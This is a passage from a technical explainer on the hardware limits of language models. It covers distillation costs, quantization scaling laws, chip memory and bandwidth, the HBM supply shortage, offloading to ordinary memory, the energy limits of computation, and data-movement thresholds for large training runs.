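The terms cover training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher, which has N_T parameters and D_T training tokens. Busbridge and colleagues find that direct training is always better if a developer has to train a teacher for just one student. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the teacher will train many students or is useful in its own right.

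These experiments measure loss on English web text. Many recent small models learn instead from answers and chains of reasoning that a larger model wrote, so direct training could catch up at a quite different point for them.

### Who pays for the large model

Suppose a developer distills Llama 3-70B into an 8-billion-parameter network, using 1 trillion tokens. The table uses the conventional memory figures and leaves out activations and caches.

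| Stage | Who provides the hardware | Compute | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | Meta | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,120 GB |
| Run the teacher over the student's text | The developer of the student | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 140 GB |
| Train the student | The developer of the student | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | 128 GB |
| Run the student | The user | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token | 16 GB |

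Running the teacher takes about three times as much arithmetic as training the student. Even so, the student's developer would need only about 60 H100s for 90 days, compared with about 2,000 for the teacher. A developer who stored the teacher's probabilities could reuse them to train later students without running the teacher again.

Meta paid to train the teacher and published it, so a developer who downloads it benefits from the larger run for free. A developer who wants a model better than any existing teacher would also have to pay for the run in the first row, or train the small network directly for much longer.

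### Storing and training with fewer bits

Quantization rounds a model's weights without changing how many there are. With b bits, each weight can take one of 2^b values. In the simplest method, these are evenly spaced between the smallest and largest weights. If the weights run from −1 to 1, then 4 bits give 16 values about 0.13 apart, and a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33. With 8 bits, the spacing is under 0.01.

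The saving for a 70-billion-parameter model is:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Saved compared with 16 bits | Growth in size that would cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | – | – |
| 8 | 70 GB | 70 GB | 2-fold |
| 4 | 35 GB | 105 GB | 4-fold |
| 3 | 26 GB | 114 GB | 5.3-fold |
| 2 | 17.5 GB | 122.5 GB | 8-fold |
| 1.58 (three possible values) | 14 GB | 126 GB | 10-fold |
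| 1 | 9 GB | 131 GB | 16-fold |

Real formats take slightly more room because they also store scaling factors. Each further cut saves fewer gigabytes, but going from 4 bits to 2 would let this model fit on a single gaming card. The last column matters because rounding makes a model worse, and a developer may need extra parameters to make up for it.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured this loss with 465 training runs, mostly on networks of 30 to 220 million parameters. When they rounded the weights after training, the loss grew exponentially as they used fewer bits, and it also grew with the amount of training text per parameter. Beyond some point, more training made the rounded model worse, even though the original kept improving.

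The two main ways of saving memory on small machines interfere with each other. A developer can train a smaller model on more text, but that makes the model harder to quantize. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version had almost 1,900 training tokens per parameter, far above the usual 20. Li and colleagues had found that longer training hardly affected the damage from 4-bit rounding, but they used much less text and measured accuracy on one task after fine-tuning. Both teams found that larger models tolerate rounding better.

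Rounding during training gives a network the chance to adapt. If only the weights have few bits, the finished model takes less memory, but training takes as much arithmetic as before. To make training cheaper, the activations need few bits too, so that the chip can do the multiplications in a faster format. Kumar and colleagues found that a network trained this way behaves like one with fewer parameters:

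N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits, and γ measures how sensitive the network is to rounding. The cube is there because the weights, the activations and the attention cache each cause a similar kind of loss. If each one alone reduced the effective size to 80%, all three together would reduce it to 51%.

They estimated that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of training compute, and that going below 4 bits would require a network more than four times larger to reach the same loss. A network four times larger at 4 bits takes as much memory as the original at 16, so most or all of the memory saving would disappear. Rounding only the weights is much less harmful. If the three parts are equally sensitive, and rounding all of them requires a network four times larger, then rounding the weights alone requires one only 1.6 times larger. At 4 bits, that network would still need 60% less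 memory than the original at 16.

Later work supports the idea of a smaller effective size but not the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula makes large errors in predicting training in low-bit floating-point formats, the kind AI chips use. Its revised law includes how a format divides its bits and how many numbers share a scaling factor. Under this law, too, more text stops helping beyond a certain amount at low precision, and that amount is larger for larger models and when fewer numbers share a scaling factor. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) proposes a simpler law that fits considerably better. The estimates of 7 to 8 bits and a fourfold penalty are therefore rough.

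Developers have since used 4-bit arithmetic in long training runs. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a run that used NVIDIA's NVFP4 format for the first 4.5 trillion tokens, then switched to 16 bits, with a schedule extending to 6 trillion tokens. Training was about 20% faster than in 16 bits, far less than the fourfold gain the number of bits might suggest. Only the inputs to the main matrix multiplications used 4 bits. The stored weights used 16, and the second copy of the weights, the optimizer's averages and the accumulated gradients used 32. The total was 18 bytes per parameter, slightly more than the conventional 16, so 4-bit training of this kind doesn't help a developer who is short of memory.

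The case for 1 or 2 bits per weight is weaker. Li and colleagues found severe losses below 4 bits when they simply rounded the weights of a trained network. Some developers instead train networks whose weights can take only two or three values. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the network's design can close much of the gap with full precision. Their runs stop at 3 bits, so their formula is a poor guide to how much quality these two- and three-value networks lose.

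A firmer limit is that a 1-bit weight can store at most 1 bit. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a 1-bit model would need at least twice as many parameters to store as much. It could still use less memory than a model with higher-precision weights, but not less than one with 2-bit weights, since 140 billion 1-bit weights and 70 billion 2-bit weights both take 17.5 GB.

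## Memory capacity and bandwidth per chip

Removing parameters and storing the rest in fewer bits both help a model fit in the memory beside a chip's processor. That memory is also growing, but more slowly than the processor's speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the usable memory on the H100 and later data-center chips, which is slightly less than advertised. The table combines those figures with peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic.

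| Chip | First sold | Memory | Bandwidth | Trillion FLOP per second | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 312 | 156 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 | 295 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 989 | 206 |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,250 | 281 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 278 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,500 | 313 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 2025 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 210 | 117 |

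NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin, is still much rarer than the GB300. In a November 2026 round of independent training tests, NVIDIA's largest Rubin entry used 1,024 chips, while its largest GB300 entry used 10,240, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The MI355X, from NVIDIA's competitor AMD, has about the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the GB300, at 288 GB and 8 TB/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*.

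From the A100 to the GB300, memory capacity per chip grew 3.5-fold, bandwidth fourfold and 16-bit arithmetic speed eightfold. Over roughly five years, that is 28%, 32% and 52% a year. Engineers call the gap between arithmetic and memory growth the memory wall. Arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory, so past some point, making the units faster doesn't speed up the computation.

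The last column of the table divides arithmetic speed by bandwidth, which gives the number of operations a chip must do per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. At 16 bits, this number nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100 but has hardly changed since, because bandwidth has grown about as fast as 16-bit arithmetic speed.

The gap is larger when chips use their fastest formats. A GB300 can do 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, 48 times the A100's 16-bit rate. Because 4-bit weights are a quarter the size of 16-bit ones, the GB300 can read 16 times as many weights per second as the A100. Overall, it can do three times as much arithmetic for each weight it reads.

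### The speed limit for a single user

Because a chip has to read every weight that a token uses, its speed for a single user can't exceed

tokens per second = bandwidth / bytes read per token

At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3-70B's weights take up 70 GB. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens per second. The limit is 29 on an A100 and 114 on a GB300. According to *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of online study notes, an H100 is only 1.7 times as fast as an A100 for a single user but costs about three times as much to rent.

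Software can partly get past this limit. A small model can guess several tokens ahead, and the large model can then check them all in one pass through its weights. Very small models tend to run slower than the limit allows because, when a token takes less than a millisecond, the chip spends much of that time starting and coordinating many separate steps. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of chips, but that latency, the delay before data arrives, hasn't improved at all.

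### Serving many users together

With batching, users share each reading of the weights but not of the caches. If the weights take W bytes, each user's key-value cache takes K bytes and there are U users, the limit on their combined speed is

total tokens per second = U × bandwidth / (W + U × K)

If each user of Llama 3-70B has 2,000 tokens of text and the cache uses 8-bit numbers, each user's cache takes 0.33 GB. In the table, these caches fill all the memory left after loading the 70 GB of weights, with none set aside for other software.

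| Chip | Users | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one user | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| H100, full | 30 | 42 | 1,260 |
| H200, full | 216 | 34 | 7,400 |
| GB300, full | 634 | 29 | 18,200 |

An H100 serving thirty users produces 26 times as much text in total as it does for one user, and each user waits only slightly longer per token. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it can serve nearly six times as many users at once because the weights take up 70 GB on either chip, which leaves all of the extra memory for caches. Even at full capacity, each of these chips takes longer to read memory than to do the arithmetic in 8 bits.

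A company with thousands of customers can therefore generate far more text per chip than someone running a model at home. The advantage shrinks as texts get longer, because each user's cache takes up more memory and takes longer to read.

### What limits the memory on a chip

HBM consists of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory as in a laptop. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a single transistor connects the capacitor to a wire shared with many other cells. The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second. The capacitor also has to hold enough charge for the circuit at the end of the wire to distinguish a 1 from a 0, which makes the cells hard to shrink.

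Manufacturers fit more memory beside a processor by stacking DRAM chips. The total capacity is the number of stacks times the chips per stack times the capacity of each chip. For the B300, which is closely related to the GB300, that is 8 × 12 × 3 GB, or 288 GB.

Height is one limit on how many memory chips a stack can hold. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that a stack has to be as tall as the processor beside it. The industry standard used to allow 720 micrometers, which 12 chips nearly fill. It now allows 775, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer, which makes room for 16. To fit 20 or more, manufacturers would probably need either thinner chips, which bend and break more easily, or a way to join chips without the small metal bumps that now separate them. They have repeatedly postponed joining chips without bumps because it is difficult and expensive.

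Taller stacks also fail more often. If each chip bonds correctly 99% of the time, 92% of 8-chip stacks will work, but only 89% of 12-chip stacks and 85% of 16-chip stacks. In practice the losses are probably greater, because slight misalignments that don't matter in one layer can add up over many. Patel and colleagues think defects from making the DRAM chips are an even bigger problem than defects from stacking them.

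Heat is another difficulty because it has to escape through the stack, and DRAM loses its charge faster when hot. The memory then needs more frequent rewriting, which uses more power. Patel and colleagues report that HBM faults are the most common reason AI chips fail in large data centers.

Adding more stacks would raise both capacity and bandwidth, but each stack needs space along the processor's edge. More than 1,000 wires connect an HBM3E stack to the processor. These wires must be short and are too dense for a circuit board, so the processor and the stacks sit side by side on a layer of silicon wiring. Memory can use only two of the processor's four edges, because the other two hold the processor's other connections. NVIDIA gained more edge in the B200 by joining two processor chips in one package, but a bigger package needs a bigger layer of wiring. NVIDIA's 2025 plans included a future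 chip, Rubin Ultra, with 1,024 GB of memory. That capacity could come from, for instance, 16 stacks that each contain sixteen 4 GB memory chips.

Processors also have a small amount of on-chip memory, called SRAM. SRAM usually uses six transistors per bit, so it takes up much more area than DRAM, but it is faster and sits next to the arithmetic units. Yuan and colleagues list 50 to 112 MB of on-chip memory for an H200, with a bandwidth of about 80 TB/s, 17 times that of its HBM.

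Holding 70 GB of weights in SRAM would take at least 625 such chips. Even if only one of them worked at a time, the single-user limit would rise to about 1,100 tokens per second, not counting the time to pass data between chips. Groq and Cerebras build processors around SRAM. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the bandwidth of Groq's chip as 150 TB/s, nearly 19 times that of a B200. SRAM makes sense for someone who needs very fast answers and can afford many chips, but it is a poor way to run a large model on a small machine.

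### The supply of memory

Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory's share of component spending by NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from about half in early 2024 to nearly two-thirds by the end of 2025. Their total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for around $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. In the second half of 2025, the four companies used nearly all the world's HBM.

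Epoch AI also estimated the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's bandwidth. The total was 68 to 75 million TB/s, equivalent to about 21 million H100s, and was growing about 4.1-fold a year (range 4.0 to 4.5). Bandwidth per chip has risen by only about a third each year, so most of this growth must come from selling more chips. The estimate leaves out smaller manufacturers and includes chips that may never have been used.

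Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how much work a chip can do for users. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) therefore introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works as an agent, with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process.

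Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation (which includes the B200 and GB300). Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak compute.

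According to the index, a GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as an H200, though it has only twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. Part of the reason is again that the weights take a fixed amount of memory. At 8 bits, the weights of Llama 3-70B take 70 GB and a cache for 262,000 tokens takes 43 GB, so an H200 can hold the weights and one such cache, while a GB300 can hold the weights and four. The GB300 also supports 4-bit arithmetic and has faster links to other chips.

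The index measures potential rather than actual output. When Epoch checked it with Kimi K3, a large open model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted speed. The 4.6-fold growth still holds if older chips fall equally far short, but the true growth was slower if software makes better use of older chips than of newer ones.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the step from a GB300 to a Rubin chip is 2.2-fold on the index rather than eightfold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* finds that demand for tokens is growing faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch expects everyday users to switch to smaller, cheaper models as a result.

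Memory is already in short supply, and in October 2026 the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said the shortage would last through 2030. Reports differ on how much of the company's future output is still for sale. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, whereas Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that it has sold out through 2029. The Hindustan Times article also cites a forecast that the industry's capacity to make DRAM will grow by only 50% between 2026 and 2028.

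The shortage extends to ordinary computers because HBM and other DRAM compete for the same factories. HBM also stores less data in the same chip area because its vertical wiring takes up space. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, compared with 0.296 for its DDR4, an older kind of ordinary memory. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, HBM could take up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. Some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year ago. The models that fit on a gaming card keep improving, but one such card, the RTX 5090, launched at $1,999 and now sells for at least $4,900.

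### Moving data to ordinary memory or disk

Software can get around a chip's limited memory by keeping most of the data elsewhere and fetching it when the chip needs it. Yuan and colleagues list these figures for a server with an H200:

| Where the data sits | Capacity | Speed | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | about $20 |
| The server's ordinary memory | 2–4 TB | about 200 GB/s | $5–12 |
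| Solid-state disk | over 10 TB | 5–14 GB/s | about $0.10 |

In slightly older servers, the usual link between the server's memory and the chip carries about 26 GB per second in practice. If all 70 GB of Llama's weights had to cross that link for every token, a single user would get one token every 2.7 seconds. Reading them from a disk instead would take 5 to 14 seconds per token. This is tolerable for a job that can run overnight, but not for a conversation.

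A mixture-of-experts model does much better because each token uses only some of its weights. At 4 bits per weight, Meituan's LongCat-Flash takes 280 GB, more than even a GB300 can hold, but its 27 billion active parameters take only 13.5 GB. If the server's CPU does the arithmetic, so the weights don't have to cross the link, ordinary memory at 200 GB/s allows up to about 15 tokens per second for one user. Cheap memory can therefore be enough to run a very large model of this type at a usable speed for a single user.

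Caches are even easier to move. Patel and colleagues describe systems that keep caches in HBM while users are active, in ordinary memory when they pause, and on disk after a long break. Reloading a 43 GB cache over the same link takes under two seconds, while recomputing it on an H100 would take at least a minute and a half.

Training can tolerate a slow link much better than generating text can, because each weight that crosses the link gets used on many thousands of tokens. MegaTrain, Yuan and colleagues' system for training with the weights in ordinary memory, takes advantage of this. While the chip works on one layer, the next is already on its way. The chip can do this without waiting as long as

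2P/R ≤ 2PT/F

P is the number of parameters in the layer, R is the link's speed in bytes per second, T is the number of tokens in the batch, and F is the chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP per second. The left side is the time to send the layer at 16 bits per parameter, and the right side is the time for its forward pass. P cancels out, leaving T ≥ F/R, so larger layers don't need larger batches. At 250 trillion FLOP per second and 26 GB/s, a batch of about 10,000 tokens is enough. MegaTrain used batches of at least 130,000 tokens in one set of tests.

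The loss of speed is therefore modest. On an A100 with an ordinary link, MegaTrain reached 41% of the chip's peak speed with a 7-billion-parameter model and 37% with a 32-billion-parameter one, close to the 40% that a large cluster might achieve. On the newer GH200, it reached 25–29%. Its speed fell by almost a third when it sent each layer only after the previous one had finished. Recomputing activations adds about a third to the arithmetic. In fine-tuning tests on mathematics problems, its models were as accurate as those trained with other systems.

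A full training run is much less practical. The table shows the time to train on 20 tokens per parameter, based on the speeds that Yuan and colleagues measured on a 2020 gaming card with 24 GB of memory and on the GH200. The last row is an estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming it would run at the speed they measured for a 32-billion-parameter one.

| Chip | Parameters | Training tokens | Time |
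|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 3 billion | 60 billion | 1.1 years |
| RTX 3090 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.8 years |
| RTX 3090 | 14 billion | 280 billion | 26 years |
| GH200 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 8 months |
| 250 trillion FLOP per second | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 75 years |

Even these runs are short by current standards, since Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on more than ten times the text assumed in the last row.

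Yuan and colleagues suggest using disks as well, to bring trillion-parameter training "within reach of everyday systems." At 12 bytes per parameter, such a model needs 12 TB, which would cost about $1,200 on disk at their prices. But training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take a single chip about 15,000 years at the same speed.

Using more chips would shorten the run but also add memory. Finishing the 75-year run in 90 days would take about 300 chips. If they were H200s, they would have over 40 TB of HBM together, far more than the 1.1 TB that conventional training needs for a model of this size. Anyone with enough chips to train a large model from scratch in a reasonable time therefore has enough memory to do it without MegaTrain.

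## Limits set by energy and data movement

A developer who wants a training run to finish sooner can buy more chips, or wait for chips that do more with the same electricity. Physics limits both options. Beyond a certain number, extra chips spend most of their time exchanging data, and every operation takes a minimum amount of energy.

### The least energy a computation can take

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

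E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and a 0 at the output doesn't reveal which inputs produced it.

An H100 draws 700 watts (joules per second) and does up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 250 million times Landauer's bound for a single bit. An operation involves many bits, but this explains only part of the gap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list typical costs for current chips:

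| Operation | Joules |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ |
| One 16-bit operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

Even the most energy-efficient gate uses about 35,000 times Landauer's minimum energy. Transistors need some margin above this minimum to keep random thermal motion from flipping bits. Wires are a larger problem because the chip has to charge or discharge them whenever their signals change.

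Moving data therefore uses most of the energy in a small machine with one user. At these rates, reading Llama 3-70B's 4-bit weights takes 1.4 joules per token, while the arithmetic takes about 0.02 joules. A busy data center uses much less energy per token because it batches requests.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient chips could become without abandoning the current technology, called CMOS. Their formula adds the energy for transistors to the energy for wires:

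E = Qn + cℓnV²

Q is the energy to switch a transistor, n the number of transistors that switch per operation, c the capacitance per meter of wire, ℓ the length of wire per transistor and V the voltage. The formula uses n twice, on the assumption that each switching transistor charges one wire.

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
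| Capacitance per meter | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Wire per transistor | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The lowest transistor count comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time. The highest count assumes ten times as many transistors, with the extra ones controlling the calculation, and that they all switch. The worst case for capacitance is today's value, which has hardly changed in 15 years. Today's voltage is about 0.7 volts, and lowering it saves a lot of energy because the wire energy depends on the square of the voltage. But at very low voltages transistors leak current, which cancels the saving.

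Sampling from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the team divides by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the range is roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

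The published range for the wires appears to contain an error, since it matches a calculation with V instead of V². With every quantity in the middle of its range, the formula gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with V² and 3.6 × 10¹⁵ with V. Both are within a factor of two of the published estimate, so the error matters little. The wire length covers only the arithmetic circuits and omits the long wires to memory, which is a bigger reason to doubt the estimate. Real chips may therefore stop improving well before they reach this limit.

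### How much room is left in 2026

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading chips had doubled every two years. NVIDIA's Rubin chip does 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits in training, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives the chip's power draw as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the setting, which is plausible, although a wiki is a weak source. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt building with 40,000 of these chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including the building's other equipment.

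| Bits | H100, operations per joule | Rubin, operations per joule | Estimated ceiling | Room left above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130–170 times |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120–155 times |
| 4 | – | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240–310 times |

So most of the 200-fold improvement is still available. At 40% a year, a 150-fold gain would take about 15 years. But at 16 bits, Rubin is only 20–60% more efficient than the H100, which came out four years earlier. Growth of 40% a year would have made it nearly four times as efficient. At 8 bits the gain is about threefold, which is much closer to the trend. Chip designers now get much of their improvement by using fewer bits per number, which they can't reduce much further.

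Useful work per joule can grow faster than operations per joule, because chips are often idle while they wait for data. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin systems produce up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as GB300 systems when models work as agents. NVIDIA made this measurement itself, and the figure is a maximum, so other gains may be much smaller. SemiAnalysis estimates that Rubin systems would generate 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 setup, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*.

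If chips reached the ceiling, a small machine could do far more. A 700-watt H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 500 years to repeat Llama 3-70B's original training. A chip at the ceiling, with the same power and share of peak speed, would take 2.4 years. Energy also wouldn't stop the largest developers. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's primary energy would power about 10³⁵ FLOP at the ceiling, billions of times GPT-4's training compute.

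Chips of a different kind could pass this ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the total possible gain near Landauer's limit at about a millionfold. A simple check gives a similar answer. If a 4-bit operation needs 30 switches and each uses only Landauer's minimum energy, a chip would be about 500,000 times as efficient as the H100. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and recovers most of the energy stored in the circuit, could in principle go further, but it requires a substantial redesign of the circuits. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) says conventional chips are close to their limits and presents reversible computing as a way past them.

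Another proposal is to train a network inside its memory, so that the weights don't have to move. *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (2024) projects that a network with 10¹⁵ parameters could train on 10⁸ to 10⁹ joules, which is under 300 kilowatt-hours. This can't describe ordinary training on 20 tokens per parameter, which would take about 10³² FLOP. At Landauer's minimum, 10⁹ joules is enough for only 3.5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures, fewer than one per operation. The projection is a theoretical result about an unusual kind of hardware, and it is of little use for estimating what a language model would need.

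### Why extra chips stop helping

Training steps have to happen in order, because each uses the weights from the one before, and a text has to pass through the layers in order too. Only the work within a step can go to many chips at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, consider four ways to divide it:

| Method | What each chip handles | What the chips exchange |
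|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Different texts | Gradients, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each weight matrix | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Different layers | Activations, between one group of layers and the next |
| Expert parallelism | Different experts | Activations, to and from the experts |

Large training runs combine several ways of dividing the work. To train Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model, its developers divided the text 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

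A pipeline leaves chips idle while they wait for the first piece of work to arrive. With p groups of layers and a batch in m pieces, the idle share in a simple schedule is

(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

With eight groups, chips are idle 88% of the time if there is a single piece and 11% of the time if there are 56. Newer schedules can remove almost all of the idle time, but they also need many pieces.

Small pieces cause a different problem because they require more data movement per operation. Multiplying two d-by-d matrices takes about 2d³ FLOP and moves 3d² numbers, so halving d halves the arithmetic per number moved. An H100 working in 8 bits needs matrices about 900 numbers on each side to keep its arithmetic units busy. Dividing a fixed batch among ever more chips eventually makes the pieces too small for that.

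Larger batches would allow larger pieces. But a batch only serves to estimate which way the weights should move, and once the estimate is good, more text hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an earlier approximation for the fall in loss from one step:

ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + s/b)

Here b is the batch size and s measures how noisy the estimate is. At b = s, a step achieves half the greatest possible improvement. A batch nine times as large achieves 90% of the greatest possible improvement, so the step needs nine times as much arithmetic to make 1.8 times as much progress.

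### The thresholds for a three-month run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated training runs of different sizes and searched for the best way to divide each one. They assumed three months of training and 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the training compute at which chips fall below 80% of the efficiency that a single chip can sustain.

| Hardware | Ordinary network | Mixture of experts |
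|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, with a tenth of the delays | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, with its fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

A simplified formula in the paper gives 1.9 × 10²⁸ for the H100, which agrees with the simulation. The newer H100 has a lower threshold than the A100 because its arithmetic speed grew more than its bandwidth. Past the threshold, adding chips still shortens the run, but each added chip shortens it by less.

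Latency sets a harder limit because each matrix multiplication takes at least about 9 microseconds to start and share its result, however many chips there are. A network with 120 layers has two multiplications per layer in each direction, so a training step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, that is enough text for a model of roughly 370 trillion parameters, which takes 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes 100 layers, which gives 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP, close to its published figure of 2 × 10³¹.

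Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest with a public estimate in the earlier sections. The H100's bandwidth threshold is 40 times higher, and the latency limit is 40,000 times higher. If the largest runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, they will reach the bandwidth threshold around the start of 2028.

Both limits depend heavily on batch size. The main estimate assumes that batches grow slowly as models improve. Another scaling law, published days before Epoch's article, allows larger batches, so efficiency is lost at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. A third law allows even larger batches and raises that threshold to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The batch size assumption is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because companies publish little about how they choose batch sizes.

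Longer runs also raise both limits, which grow with the square of the training time. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A nine-month run would raise the limits ninefold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³² FLOP.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* was last revised on November 13, 2024, and there seems to be no published recalculation for the chips of 2026, which have much faster links. In a Rubin rack, 72 chips exchange data at 3.6 terabytes per second each, double the rate of the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). The rack's connections to the outside carry 28.8 terabytes per second in total, according to Glenn K. Lockwood. That is 0.4 terabytes per second per chip, a ninth of the rate inside the rack.

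Putting these figures into the simplified formula, with each rack as one unit, raises the bandwidth threshold above 10³¹ FLOP. Latency would then reduce efficiency first, at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. These estimates are very rough, because the formula depends on the square or fourth power of its inputs. The simulation of H100s with fast links everywhere gave only 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is a safer guide. The 2 × 10²⁸ figure is probably too low for a cluster of Rubin racks.

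Power and money may well stop developers sooner. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, a 90-day run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 0.9 gigawatts in NVIDIA's Rubin building design, and a run at the latency limit would need a thousand times that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. According to The Decoder, a separate Epoch AI study found that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be feasible by 2030, with power and chip supply as the biggest obstacles.

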